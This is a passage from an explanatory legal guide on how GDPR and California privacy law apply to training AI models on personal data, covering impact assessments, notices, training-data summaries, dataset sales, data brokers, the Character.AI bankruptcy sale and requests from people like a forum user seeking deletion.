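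| Removed because of health information | 5,000 | 0, if including them is proportionate |
| Removed because the user turned off training | 500 | 500 |
| Available if the company wins its main argument | 94,500 | 99,500 |
| Available without consent if it loses | 0 | 0 |

The difference of 5,000 chats comes entirely from Article 9 of the GDPR. For the remaining chats, the two laws have similar tests, based on what people expected and how much data the company needs, but the GDPR also requires the company to weigh its interests against those of the people whose data it uses.

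### What the 2026 legislative session changed

Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026), a law firm's summary of the legislative session, lists no privacy bill that changes the purpose test. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), the Governor of California's announcement of 30 September, describes AI laws that mainly concern workplaces, healthcare, labelling AI-generated content and the misuse of people's likenesses.

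The governor vetoed AB 1542, which would have banned businesses from selling sensitive personal information or sharing it with third parties. According to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*, he considered a "categorical ban" to be "a step too far". The bill would have stopped a company from selling such information to an AI developer, but not from training its own model on it. Another bill, SB 435, would have amended the CCPA's definitions, but a committee held it back in August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB435* (2026).

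The main change to the CCPA itself is SB 923, which extends the right to delete to cover information a business obtained from someone other than the consumer. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Sourcepoint, *California’s 2027 Privacy Bills Explained (SB 923, SB 690, and AB 2561)*, 2026).

AB 2561, which takes effect the same day, may matter more to chatbot users. It prohibits an app or operating system from overriding a user's privacy setting without the user's consent. If a switch for AI training counts as a privacy setting, as it probably should, the chatbot company can't use a software update to turn training back on for the people in San Diego who turned it off.

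## Assessing risks and informing people

Even with a lawful way to use its data, a developer should take four steps before training starts: map the data, assess the risks, cut what the model doesn't need, and publish a notice. Neither law prescribes this order, but it is practical because a developer can't judge the risks of data it hasn't located, and a notice written before the cuts may describe data the developer no longer uses.

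Suppose a recruitment company with offices in Hamburg and Oakland, large enough for the CCPA to cover it, wants to train a model that ranks job applicants. It plans to use 300,000 applications submitted through its website and 2 million professional profiles scraped from other sites. A useful data map has one row for each source, listing the people whose data it contains, the fields, the years covered, the legal basis, any other recipients and the planned deletion date. Drawing up the map may reveal people the company hadn't considered, such as the applicants' referees, whose names and phone numbers are on the application forms.

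The company should start the map before it scrapes anything, because collecting the profiles already uses personal data. At that stage, the company can only describe the sites it plans to visit and what they usually contain, so it will have to correct the map after collection.

### When the GDPR requires an impact assessment

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. It explicitly covers some cases, including large-scale use of special-category data and automated evaluations that lead to decisions with serious effects on people. For other cases, controllers can use a 2017 checklist from the Article 29 Working Party, which the EDPB has endorsed. A project that meets two of the checklist's nine criteria will usually need a DPIA.

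The ranking model meets at least three of the criteria for needing a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), since it scores people, uses data on a large scale and applies a new technology. A general-purpose language model trained on scraped text would normally meet at least two, large scale and new technology. A small classifier trained on the typing speeds of 200 adult volunteers might not need a DPIA, though its developer should write down why. The EDPB's draft scraping guidelines contain no separate rule on when scrapers need a DPIA, but they suggest publishing it as a safeguard.

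A DPIA has four compulsory parts:

- a description of the processing and its purposes;
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate;
- an assessment of the risks to the people concerned;
- the measures that will address those risks.

The DPIA must assess the risks to people, not the company's risk of a fine. For example, the ranking model might learn to mark down applicants with gaps in their work history, which would hurt parents and people who have been ill. A customer might also get the model to reproduce part of someone's application. The company must ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one, and where appropriate seek the views of the people affected. The DPIA overlaps with the balancing test for legitimate interests, but a company that relies on consent may also need a DPIA.

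If a high risk would remain despite the safeguards, Article 36 requires the company to consult its data protection authority before it starts processing the data. The authority has eight weeks to give written advice if it thinks the plan would break the GDPR. It can take six more weeks for a complex case, and can suspend these deadlines while it waits for information. It can also prohibit the processing. Because the company assesses the remaining risk itself, it has an incentive to rate that risk "medium" and avoid the consultation.

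### California's risk assessments

California's equivalent has been in force since 1 January 2026. Section 7150 of the CCPA regulations requires a business to assess the risks before it uses personal information to train certain kinds of technology. The duty applies if the business intends to use the technology for any of these purposes:

- making a "significant decision" about a consumer without meaningful human involvement, where the decision concerns financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare;
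- recognising faces or emotions, or otherwise verifying people's identity;
- identifying or profiling people from their physical or biological characteristics.

The recruitment company needs an assessment if its customers will let the model reject applicants. It may not need one under this rule if a recruiter who understands the scores reviews each application and has the authority to overrule the model.

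An earlier draft covered any model capable of such uses, but the California Privacy Protection Agency replaced this with a test of intent. Training a general chatbot therefore doesn't automatically trigger an assessment, even though an employer could use the chatbot to screen applicants. But "intends to use" includes permitting or advertising a use by others, so a developer that promotes its chatbot for automated hiring would need an assessment. It is less clear whether terms of service that don't mention hiring amount to permission.

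Section 7150 also requires a business to conduct a risk assessment if it sells personal information, or if it processes sensitive personal information for anything other than certain routine employment tasks. Training a model on customers' health records could therefore require an assessment, whatever the model is for.

The business must state its purpose in specific terms, so "to improve our services" would not be enough. It must also record the categories of information, the sources, the retention period, the approximate number of consumers, what it tells them, the benefits, the possible harms and the safeguards. Employees whose jobs involve the processing must take part, and the report must name the people who approved it. The goal is to restrict or prohibit processing whose privacy risks outweigh its benefits.

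During drafting, the agency dropped some useful requirements, including questions about the quality of the personal information and a duty to explain how each safeguard addresses the harms identified. A business can therefore list "unfair rejection" as a harm and "encryption" as a safeguard without explaining how encryption would prevent unfair rejection.

If processing began before 2026 and is still under way, the business must complete its assessment by 31 December 2027. It must submit information about all assessments from 2026 and 2027 to CalPrivacy by 1 April 2028. The submission includes the number of assessments, the kinds of processing and the categories of information involved, but not the reports. CalPrivacy or the attorney general can demand the reports, which the business must then provide within 30 days.

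| | GDPR impact assessment | California risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Processing likely to create a high risk | Activities listed in section 7150 |
| Deadline | Before processing starts | Before processing starts; 31 December 2027 for processing that began before 2026 and continues |
| Main question | Is the processing necessary and proportionate, and do the measures address the risks? | Do the privacy risks outweigh the benefits? |
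| Who contributes | Data protection officer, if there is one; affected people where appropriate | Employees involved in the processing; outside experts if the business chooses |
| Updates | When the risk changes | At least every three years; within 45 days of a material change |
| Regulator's role | Prior consultation if a high risk remains | Summary information by 1 April 2028, then by 1 April after any year with an assessment; full reports on request |

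The recruitment company can write one assessment for both laws. The California Privacy Protection Agency lets a business reuse an assessment prepared for another purpose if the business adds anything missing that California requires.

### Cutting the dataset before training

The assessment should lead the company to delete data it doesn't need. The ranking model needs qualifications, skills and job histories, but probably not photographs, home addresses or the referees' details. The company can remove these from the applications before its engineers receive them. It should also decide whether it needs all 2 million profiles. If 200,000 are duplicates and another 500,000 are more than five years old, it could drop both groups and train on the remaining 1.3 million.

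Removing duplicates also makes a model less likely to memorise someone's details. The EDPB suggests limiting a scrape to certain periods and leaving out publications that could endanger particular people, such as those at risk of abuse. It recommends that developers record when they scraped each item and check random samples to keep the data accurate, since a profile from 2016 may give a job the person left years ago.

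After the cuts, the company should update the data map and the assessment. If the model performs much worse without the older profiles, the company can put them back, but it should record the test results that justify this.

### Article 13 and Article 14 notices

Under the GDPR, the content and timing of a notice depend on where the data came from. Article 13 applies to data the company gets from the person it describes, such as what applicants write about themselves. Article 14 applies to data from any other source, including the scraped profiles and the referees' details, which came from the applicants. Deleting the referees' details during the cuts doesn't cancel any notice the company already owed them.

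Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require the company to tell people its identity, its purposes and legal basis, the recipients of the data, the retention period and their rights. Article 14 also requires it to disclose the categories of data and their source.

The company must give an Article 13 notice when it collects the data. It must give an Article 14 notice within a month, or sooner if it contacts the person or passes the data on. If the company collected the applications before it planned to train a model, it must also tell the applicants about the new purpose before training starts. Article 13's only exception is for information the person already has, so the company can't avoid telling 300,000 applicants by arguing that it would take too long. In any case, it could probably email them.

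Article 14 makes an exception where informing people is impossible or would take "disproportionate effort". The EDPB would weigh the effort against the effect on people of not being told, taking the dataset as a whole. The number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards all matter. Controllers that aren't working on archives, research or statistics shouldn't rely on the exception routinely.

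### Millions of old posts and 5,000 group members

The EDPB applies the exception to two examples. In the first, a developer collects 20 years of posts from social media pages and forums. The data may concern thousands or millions of people but contains no direct identifiers, and the developer has no way to contact the people who wrote the posts. It excludes pages on which people are directly identifiable and publishes the required information on its website. Informing everyone individually would take disproportionate effort.

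In the second example, a developer wants to fine-tune a language model on two years of discussions in a closed group of 5,000 people who share a specialised vocabulary. The developer has their full names, email addresses and participant numbers. It must inform each member, which might take only one email to a mailing list.

The developer of a general crawl can't claim the same facts as in the first example, because the crawl contains many recent pages that name people. The developer could still cite the huge number of people and the lack of contact details. Article 11 of the GDPR also helps, because it doesn't require a controller to collect extra information just to identify people and send them notices.

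The recruitment company's 1.3 million profiles fall between the two examples. They are recent and include names, but many may not include an email address. The effects on people could also be serious because the model will help decide who gets a job. The company would be wise to write to everyone whose address it has, and rely on a public notice only for the rest.

The developer still needs a legal basis for the scraping even if it notifies the group of 5,000. The EDPB suggests that scrapers leave out data behind a login, which would count against copying data from a closed group.

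### What the public notice must say about sources

A developer that relies on the exception must still make the information public. The EDPB expects the notice to identify the sources precisely, specify whether they are publicly accessible and, if the developer scraped them, describe the crawler's characteristics. If a complete list is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, the developer must list as many sources as it can, describe the types it left out and explain why it left them out.

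A notice that says only "We use publicly available information from the internet" therefore falls well short. A better notice would name the crawler, say that it collected profiles from 14 listed sites between March and May 2026, and explain that the company left out the addresses of several hundred personal websites because listing them would expose their owners. It is good practice to go further and publish a searchable list of domains and page addresses, so that people can check whether their blog is on it.

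Developers that acquire a dataset from another organisation should also tell people how to contact that organisation, preferably with a link to its website and a short explanation of how it collected the data.

### California's notice at collection

Under the CCPA, a business must give notice at or before the point of collection, and may not collect personal information without it. The notice must state the categories of information collected, the purposes, the retention periods, and whether the business sells or shares the information. The recruitment company could link to the notice next to the submit button on its application form.

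The regulations contain a large exception for scrapers. A business doesn't have to give a notice at collection if it neither collects information directly from consumers nor controls that collection, and doesn't sell or share the information. If the recruitment company scrapes the profiles of a person in Hamburg and a person in Oakland from the same site, it may therefore owe the first an Article 14 notice but not owe the second a notice at collection. Its general privacy policy must still cover any scraped data that counts as personal information. Companies that sell such data may have separate duties as data brokers.

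### AB 2013: does the training data include personal information?

Since 1 January 2026, another California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. It applies to free and paid systems that Californians can use and that were released or substantially modified since 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) counts 12 required topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points and the dates of collection. The law exempts certain security, aviation and defence systems but has no minimum company size, so it can apply to start-ups that are too small for the CCPA.

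AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether their datasets include personal information. McConihe and Cohen (2026) note that the law uses the CCPA's definition, which excludes "publicly available" information. A developer that trained only on named people's public posts could therefore argue that its datasets include none. Developers must separately disclose whether they used "aggregate consumer information", which describes groups of consumers without identifying anyone.

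In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined how three large developers responded. OpenAI briefly described its sources in broad terms and said it takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information. Google issued one brief statement for all its generative AI services, saying that some datasets include "aggregate consumer information and/or personal information". Readers can't tell which of the two Google used, or for which product. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every topic.

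Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three disclosures is specific enough to protect personal data. They attribute part of the problem to amendments that reduced the bill's requirement from "a description" of the datasets to a high-level summary. People can learn from such a summary that a developer uses personal information, but they would need to be able to search the dataset to find out whether it includes theirs. Outsiders also struggle to verify the summaries, because a model may have memorised something without ever repeating it.

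### xAI's challenge

Elon Musk's company xAI sued in late 2025 to stop California from enforcing AB 2013. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. The company argues that the law compels it to speak, takes its trade secrets and is too vague. California replies that the summaries the law requires are factual product information and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

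On 4 March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026), he found that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to prove the law unconstitutional. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information ends. Popular AI reports that the court had not ruled by 28 November, so developers must still publish their summaries.

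The summaries that companies have published so far are vague, which makes it harder for xAI to claim that compliance gives away secrets, but also harder for California to show that the law gives consumers useful information. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so even a ruling for California wouldn't settle whether the law is constitutional.

### The EU's public summary of training content

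In the EU, Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including open-source models, to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Providers must use a template from the European Commission. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists the template's main contents as the types and approximate amount of data, the public and private datasets, the scraped sources, any data from users, and synthetic data. For scraped data, providers must name their crawlers, give the collection period and list the top 10% of domains. Smaller companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

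A large provider that scraped a million domains would have to name only 100,000 of them. People who posted on a small local forum would probably not find it on the list. The EDPB's draft is stricter because it starts from a complete list of sources and lets developers shorten it only for good reason.

The European Commission says the summary should help people exercise their rights, including data protection rights. But in the template, providers only have to state which of their services supplied user data and what type of data it was, such as text or images. People have to consult the provider's privacy statement for further details about personal data. The summary therefore doesn't replace an Article 13 or 14 notice.

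The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, and the recent delay to other parts of the AI Act did not change that date. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

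### How fully developers have complied

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no training content summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI in January 2026, five months after the duty to publish them began. It found four from smaller providers, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that was not labelled as the required summary.

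The researchers graded all five against 242 criteria. Some measured transparency, such as whether the provider had filled in a field clearly and completely, and others measured how useful the answers were. Apertus, a family of Swiss models, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. Its document lacked the section on user data, and one answer stated that Microsoft follows the laws on personal information.

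The scores measure how well providers completed the form rather than how well they protected people. Bria AI scored highly partly because it trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires little detail. The researchers also chose the weighting themselves and counted optional fields as if they were compulsory.

Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. In August, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider had named the websites it crawled, even though the template asks for domains. Some providers, including Mistral, had not identified their crawlers, so website owners couldn't tell which ones to block. The lab also found that providers rarely explained how they handle people's requests about their data.

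By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to need one but had none. About a third were missing in both this count and the earlier one, so the increase in missing summaries doesn't show that compliance got worse. Some of the 46 models may not need a separate summary, because one document can cover several models. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received a D+ for usefulness, while Pleias, a small French company, received an A+ for both of its summaries.

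## Selling, sharing or publishing a dataset

A developer that can lawfully train on a dataset may still have no right to give it to anyone else. The GDPR's definition of processing includes "dissemination or otherwise making available", so giving someone a copy needs its own justification. California has separate rules for selling personal information.

Suppose the company behind a language-learning app has offices in Amsterdam and San Diego. It has recorded 60,000 learners in the EU and 60,000 in California to grade their pronunciation. A speech-AI company in Texas offers to buy all the recordings.

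### Whether the sale fits the original purpose

For the EU recordings, the app company first needs a legal basis for the disclosure. It could cite legitimate interests, and Article 6(1)(f) lets it count the buyer's interests as well as its own. But when the Dutch tennis association sold its members' details, the CJEU pointed out that the association could have asked them first. The app company could ask learners the next time they open the app, so it would struggle to show that it needs to sell the recordings without asking.

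The company must also respect purpose limitation. Unless the learners consent or a law provides for the new use, Article 6(4) makes the company compare the new purpose with the old one. It must consider:

- any link between the two purposes;
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned;
- the nature of the data, in particular whether it is special-category data or concerns criminal offences;
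- the possible consequences for people;
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

In *Digi* (2022), a Hungarian internet provider had copied customers' details into a test database to fix a fault. The CJEU saw a clear link between correcting such errors and providing the service customers had paid for, but held that the provider could not keep the copy once it had finished. The app company could make a similar argument if it used the recordings to fix its own grading software.

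The sale is much harder to defend. Learners who practise Spanish vowels don't expect a stranger to build synthetic voices from their recordings, and someone could misuse a cloned voice. Replacing names with codes and forbidding the buyer to clone individuals would help, but probably not enough. Recital 50 suggests that a compatible use can rest on the original legal basis, but a contract for language lessons doesn't obviously cover selling the recordings. The safe course is to ask learners for consent that names the buyer.

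### Sending the recordings to Texas

The GDPR restricts sending personal data out of the European Economic Area even when the disclosure is otherwise lawful. A transfer is simplest when the European Commission has decided that the destination protects data adequately. For the United States, the decision covers only organisations that have joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. The EU's General Court upheld that decision in September 2025, but the challenger appealed, so a seller should check that it is still in force before relying on it.

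If the Texas company hasn't joined, the two companies can sign the Commission's standard contractual clauses. They must then assess whether American law, including surveillance law, would let the buyer keep its promises. They can also rely on people's explicit consent after warning them about the risks, but Article 49 reserves this option for exceptional cases.

It is less clear whether publishing a dataset openly counts as transferring it abroad. In *Lindqvist*, decided in 2003 under the law that preceded the GDPR, the CJEU held that a woman who put information on a Swedish parish's web page, hosted in the EU, had not transferred it abroad merely because people elsewhere could open the page. A court might treat a dataset offered for bulk download worldwide differently. Uploading the files to an American hosting company is more clearly a transfer, because the company itself receives them.

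### What the scraper, the broker and the buyer answer for

Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, a firm that sells a ready-made scraped dataset and the developer that trains on it are separate controllers, unless they decide the purposes and means together. The draft does not address the role of data brokers that scrape and hold data for others without intending to train models themselves.

The GDPR still applies to these brokers, and they may have the weakest claim to legitimate interests, because they collect the data before they know who will use it or for what purpose. The EDPB chose not to assess that claim.

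The draft does cover the broker's customers. A developer must identify its own legal basis before reusing scraped data, and must consider the datasets it intends to use when judging whether its processing is lawful. The EDPB doesn't specify how far the developer must investigate the seller. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, gives more practical advice. It tells developers to check that the documentation names the source, that the dataset isn't obviously the product of an offence or the subject of a public sanction, and that there is no glaring reason to doubt its lawfulness. It recommends further checks if the dataset contains sensitive data.

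The CNIL asks for less than a full audit. A buyer that receives a clear description of the dataset and finds nothing suspicious has done much of what it asks, even if the seller lied. This would not be true if the buyer saw passport scans in the first hundred files.

### Dataset hosts after *Russmedia*

Sites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle let people upload datasets for others to download. The CJEU's December 2025 ruling in *Russmedia* (C-492/23) makes it riskier for their operators to argue that they only provide storage and that the uploader alone is responsible for the contents.

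Russmedia ran a Romanian classified advertising website. It removed a false advertisement about sexual services within an hour of the victim's complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The court treated Russmedia and the advertiser as joint controllers because Russmedia published advertisements for its own commercial purposes, its terms allowed it to copy, change and pass on the content, and it influenced how the content appeared. The court also held that Russmedia could not avoid its GDPR duties by relying on the EU rule that shields hosts from liability for content they don't know about.

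A commercial dataset host has some of the same features as the online marketplace in Russmedia. It may sort uploads into categories, generate previews of them and reserve broad rights over them in its terms. A university archive that stores researchers' files and earns nothing from them looks less like that marketplace. The CJEU does not appear to have decided a case about a dataset host, so an operator can still argue that its position is different.

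If the ruling did apply, dataset hosts would find the duties hard to carry out. Staff can read a single advertisement before it appears, but they can't read 10 million captions. A host could instead require uploaders to identify themselves and declare any sensitive data, scan a sample, and hold back suspicious uploads. The court's demand for measures against unlawful copying would be even harder to meet, because dataset hosts exist to let people copy data. Controlled access, in which each user applies for the files, would come closest to meeting it.

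### What counts as a sale in California

The CCPA defines a sale as disclosing personal information or making it available to a third party "for monetary or other valuable consideration". If the Texas company gave the app company speech software in exchange for the data, that would still be a sale, and so would a swap of datasets. Releasing a dataset for anyone to download is probably not a sale if the publisher gets nothing in return. But it is still a use of the information, so it would have to pass California's purpose test.

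The app company has to pass that test as well. Learners who recorded themselves to get a grade would hardly expect the company to sell the recordings, so it needs their consent unless it clearly told them at sign-up that it planned to. If it did, they still have a right to opt out at any time. The company must offer a link for this, obey browser signals that make the same request, and stop selling within 15 business days. It must also wait 12 months before asking someone who opted out to reconsider.

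The default is reversed for children. If the company knows that a learner is under 16, or wilfully disregards the learner's age, it may not sell the recording without permission. Learners aged 13 to 15 can give permission themselves, but a parent must decide for a younger child.

Suppose 4,000 of the 60,000 Californian learners are under 16, and the company has permission to sell the recordings of 300 of them. Of the 56,000 older learners, 2,500 have opted out. The company may sell the recordings of 53,500 older learners and 300 children, or 53,800 learners in total.

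It also needs a contract with the buyer. Under section 1798.100(d) and the regulations, the contract must:

- state the limited and specific purposes for which the buyer may use the information;
- require the buyer to comply with the CCPA and give the information the same level of protection;
- let the seller take reasonable steps to make sure that the buyer does so;
- require the buyer to tell the seller if it can no longer meet its obligations;
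- let the seller stop and remedy unauthorised use.

"Any AI-related purpose" would be too vague for the first term. A buyer without a compliant contract is not allowed to use or keep the information, so checking the contract is in the buyer's interest too. The learners must receive explicit notice and a chance to opt out before the buyer resells the recordings.

Downloading data from an open website doesn't remove these problems. A data broker doesn't make people's details "publicly available" under the CCPA by posting them online, unless a court counts the broker as widely distributed media.

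### Data brokers and the deletion platform

A business that sells information about people with whom it has no direct relationship is a data broker under California law. The app company isn't a broker for recordings that its own learners made, but the Texas company would become one if it resold them. A firm that scrapes Californians' profiles to sell to AI labs would also be a broker if it meets the CCPA's thresholds and the profiles count as personal information. Even a small start-up can reach the CCPA's 100,000-consumer threshold by selling scraped profiles.

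Brokers must register with CalPrivacy by 31 January after each year in which they act as brokers. Since 2026, an amendment called SB 361 has also required them to disclose at registration whether, in the past year, they sold consumers' data to a developer of a generative AI system or model, or shared it with one. They don't have to name the developer. A person who learns that a broker answered "yes" can't tell which model contains the data, or whether their own record was included.

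The same registration rules support the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which CalPrivacy opened to the public in January 2026. Californians, who previously had to write to each broker separately, can now send one request to every registered broker. Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to check the platform at least every 45 days, delete the information of anyone they can match, and tell their service providers to do the same. After each check, they have 45 days to act on the requests, so a record could remain for about 90 days after the person asked for its deletion. Brokers must also keep deleting any new information they acquire about that person.

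DROP works less well for training data than for marketing lists. It matches people by details such as email addresses, phone numbers, and names combined with birth dates. A collection of scraped faces or forum posts may contain none of these, so the broker won't find the person. Information that the CCPA treats as publicly available is exempt. A deletion by the broker doesn't by itself remove a copy that an AI lab has already bought, though a lab that is a registered broker will receive the request directly.

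### MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC after their withdrawal

Like MS-Celeb-1M, the face collection that Microsoft withdrew in 2019, the DukeMTMC dataset stayed in use after its withdrawal. It consists of footage that eight surveillance cameras recorded on the Duke University campus in 2014. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) reports that the people in the footage had not consented, and that the university's researchers distributed the dataset openly to colleagues in the United States, Europe and China. DukeMTMC went offline on 2 June 2019, after the *Financial Times* and two independent researchers drew attention to it.

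In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) examined how nearly 1,000 papers citing MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC or Labeled Faces in the Wild, an older face collection, used the data. They concluded that derivative datasets and models, unclear licences and poor dataset management could all create new ethical problems. A derivative dataset might add labels to the original pictures or keep only the cleaner ones. Narayanan describes the findings in Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*, which reports at least 20 datasets derived from Labeled Faces in the Wild alone.

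*Multimodal datasets* (2021) cites the team's work as showing that withdrawn collections remained widely available through file-sharing sites and derivative datasets, and that published papers used them hundreds of times in the months after they were withdrawn.

Use of the original MS-Celeb-1M has probably declined, but its pictures are still circulating. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects that used the dataset on 10 December 2022, compared with 21 in an earlier study, and describes the withdrawn datasets as no longer publicly available. But the researchers searched for the datasets by name, and derivatives usually have new names, so the search would miss many of the copies that concerned Peng and colleagues. The comparison of face-disguising methods mentioned earlier still used a derivative of MS-Celeb-1M in 2026.

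Peng and colleagues recommend dividing responsibility among everyone who handles a dataset, because the original curator can't control it alone. The GDPR already does this in principle by giving each recipient its own duties. In practice, someone who downloads a later version of a face dataset may not know that an earlier version existed or was withdrawn.

### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Users' data can also be sold when a company goes bankrupt. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters and companions, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The company told users in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) that it wanted to sell or license all or nearly all of its assets. These assets included its AI models, training datasets and users' private conversations, according to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones,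 2026).

*AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026) reports that the chats came from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts with characters that posed as therapists. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the package also included users' profiles, IP addresses, and the company's risk scores for users it had flagged.

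The first bidder for Character.AI's platform was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed in Delaware on 13 November, one day before Character.AI selected it. Its backer, the investment firm Octave Advisors, became known only later. The contract that the two companies signed on 16 November, examined in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026), required a court order letting users' chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Character.AI's promises about privacy consents and age checks expired when the sale closed, and the buyer accepted no privacy rules for the period afterwards.

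Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). They pointed out that Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." They also objected that the buyer would be free to ignore deletion requests and resell the chats. Oregon's attorney general had already secured a court-appointed monitor to review the sale, according to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026).

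On 2 December the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for the platform, including the AI models, with a bid of over $32 million. Disney would pay $20 million for a licence to some of the intellectual property and for certain legal claims. User information would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts and chat histories, but under-18s' accounts and associated data would not. The company denied that this was "a sale of user data to a data buyer". The court had yet to approve either deal and was due to hold a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

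Under the CCPA, a transfer in a bankruptcy isn't a "sale" if the buyer takes control of all or part of the business and uses the information consistently with the law. Character.AI therefore has a respectable argument that it didn't need to offer its users an opt-out. But the same provision requires a buyer to give prominent notice before making changes materially inconsistent with what users were promised, and it doesn't permit deceptive changes to a privacy policy. A 2024 amendment, AB 1824, also requires the buyer to respect opt-outs that Californians had already given to the seller.

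The attorneys general's warning about deletion requests is therefore strongest for users in states without a comprehensive privacy law. For Californians, the buyer's duties would come from the statute even if the contract didn't mention them. That might not hold if a court order purported to free the buyer from those duties.

Leaving out minors' accounts only partly answers the most serious objection, because it depends on the company knowing who is under 18, and some children will have given a false age. The company also didn't say in its announcement whether it trained the models on minors' chats. If it trained them on those chats, the buyer will receive whatever the models retained. Jones wanted the court to pause the sale until it was clear how the company had built its models and whether it had been entitled to the underlying data. A pause would have been slow and expensive for the creditors,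 but these questions are hard to answer once the models have a new owner.

### A "research only" dataset with no consent record

Suppose a company in Lyon makes lip-reading software. A former university partner sends it a hard drive with 40,000 video clips, each showing a different person reading sentences aloud. A text file contains the words "research only". The documentation mentions consent forms, but there are none on the drive. Before anyone trains on the clips, the company should work through these questions:

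| Question | What the company finds | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the dataset, and is it still available from them? | A university in Ghent; the partner had only a copy | Ask Ghent whether it has withdrawn the dataset or removed any clips |
| Does it contain personal data? | Yes, faces and voices | The GDPR applies, even to storing the drive |
| What does the licence allow? | "Research only" | No training for a commercial product without a new licence |
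| What did the people agree to? | Unknown | The company can't rely on their consent |
| Does the company have its own legal basis? | Perhaps legitimate interests | Hard to show without knowing what the people were told |
| Is there sensitive data? | Some speakers mention an illness | Remove those clips or find an Article 9 exception |
| Can it inform people and act on withdrawals? | It has no names or contact details | Ask Ghent to pass on notices and withdrawals |
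| Has the data left the EU, or will it? | The company's cloud servers are in Virginia | Keep the files in Europe until a transfer route is in place |

A commercial licence from Ghent University, like a Creative Commons licence, would not show what the speakers had agreed to. The company would still have to follow the university's terms even if a speaker had consented.

"Research only" is also vague. It might cover a study that the company's engineers publish with academics, but it doesn't settle whether the company may later sell the model they trained for the study. The company should get a written answer before the study begins.

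In the meantime, the company should lock the drive away, give access only to the person making the enquiries, and set a deadline of a few weeks. Suppose Ghent then finds forms for 31,000 of the clips, but only 4,000 of those forms allow commercial use by other companies. If the university also grants a commercial licence, the company has a reasonable case for training its product on those 4,000 clips, except any that mention an illness. It should delete the other 36,000.

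## Answering requests about datasets and trained models

Suppose Lena Hofer, who lives in Graz, learns that a developer in Vienna has scraped a cycling forum where she posted 14 times as "velolena". The developer relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis, trained a chatbot on the posts and gave copies of the dataset to two universities. She asks the developer what data it holds about her and wants that data deleted.

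The GDPR gives her rights over the dataset and, if the chatbot's model contains personal data, over the model too. The developer must answer within a month, but it can take two more months for complex or numerous requests if it tells her about the extension. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) recommends that developers tell people whether they interpreted a request as being about the training data or the model.

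### Finding one person among millions of posts

The developer searches the dataset for "Lena Hofer" and finds nothing, because the forum showed only usernames. Article 11 of the GDPR applies to requests as well as notices. If the developer doesn't need to know who people are and can demonstrate that it can't identify Lena, it doesn't have to give her access to her data, correct it or delete it until she supplies information that identifies her.

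If the developer's search fails, it must, if possible, tell Lena that it can't find her. The CNIL also recommends telling people what information would help, such as a username, a photograph or the address of a page. Lena sends her username and links to two threads. If the developer has indexed its dataset by page address, it can probably find her posts in minutes. But the GDPR doesn't oblige it to keep every address, so a less organised developer may need much longer.

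Anyone could claim to be velolena, but the developer may ask for proof of identity only if it has reasonable doubts. A message sent from her forum account would be better evidence than a passport, because the forum never displayed the name on her passport. The developer may use whatever she sends only to handle her request.

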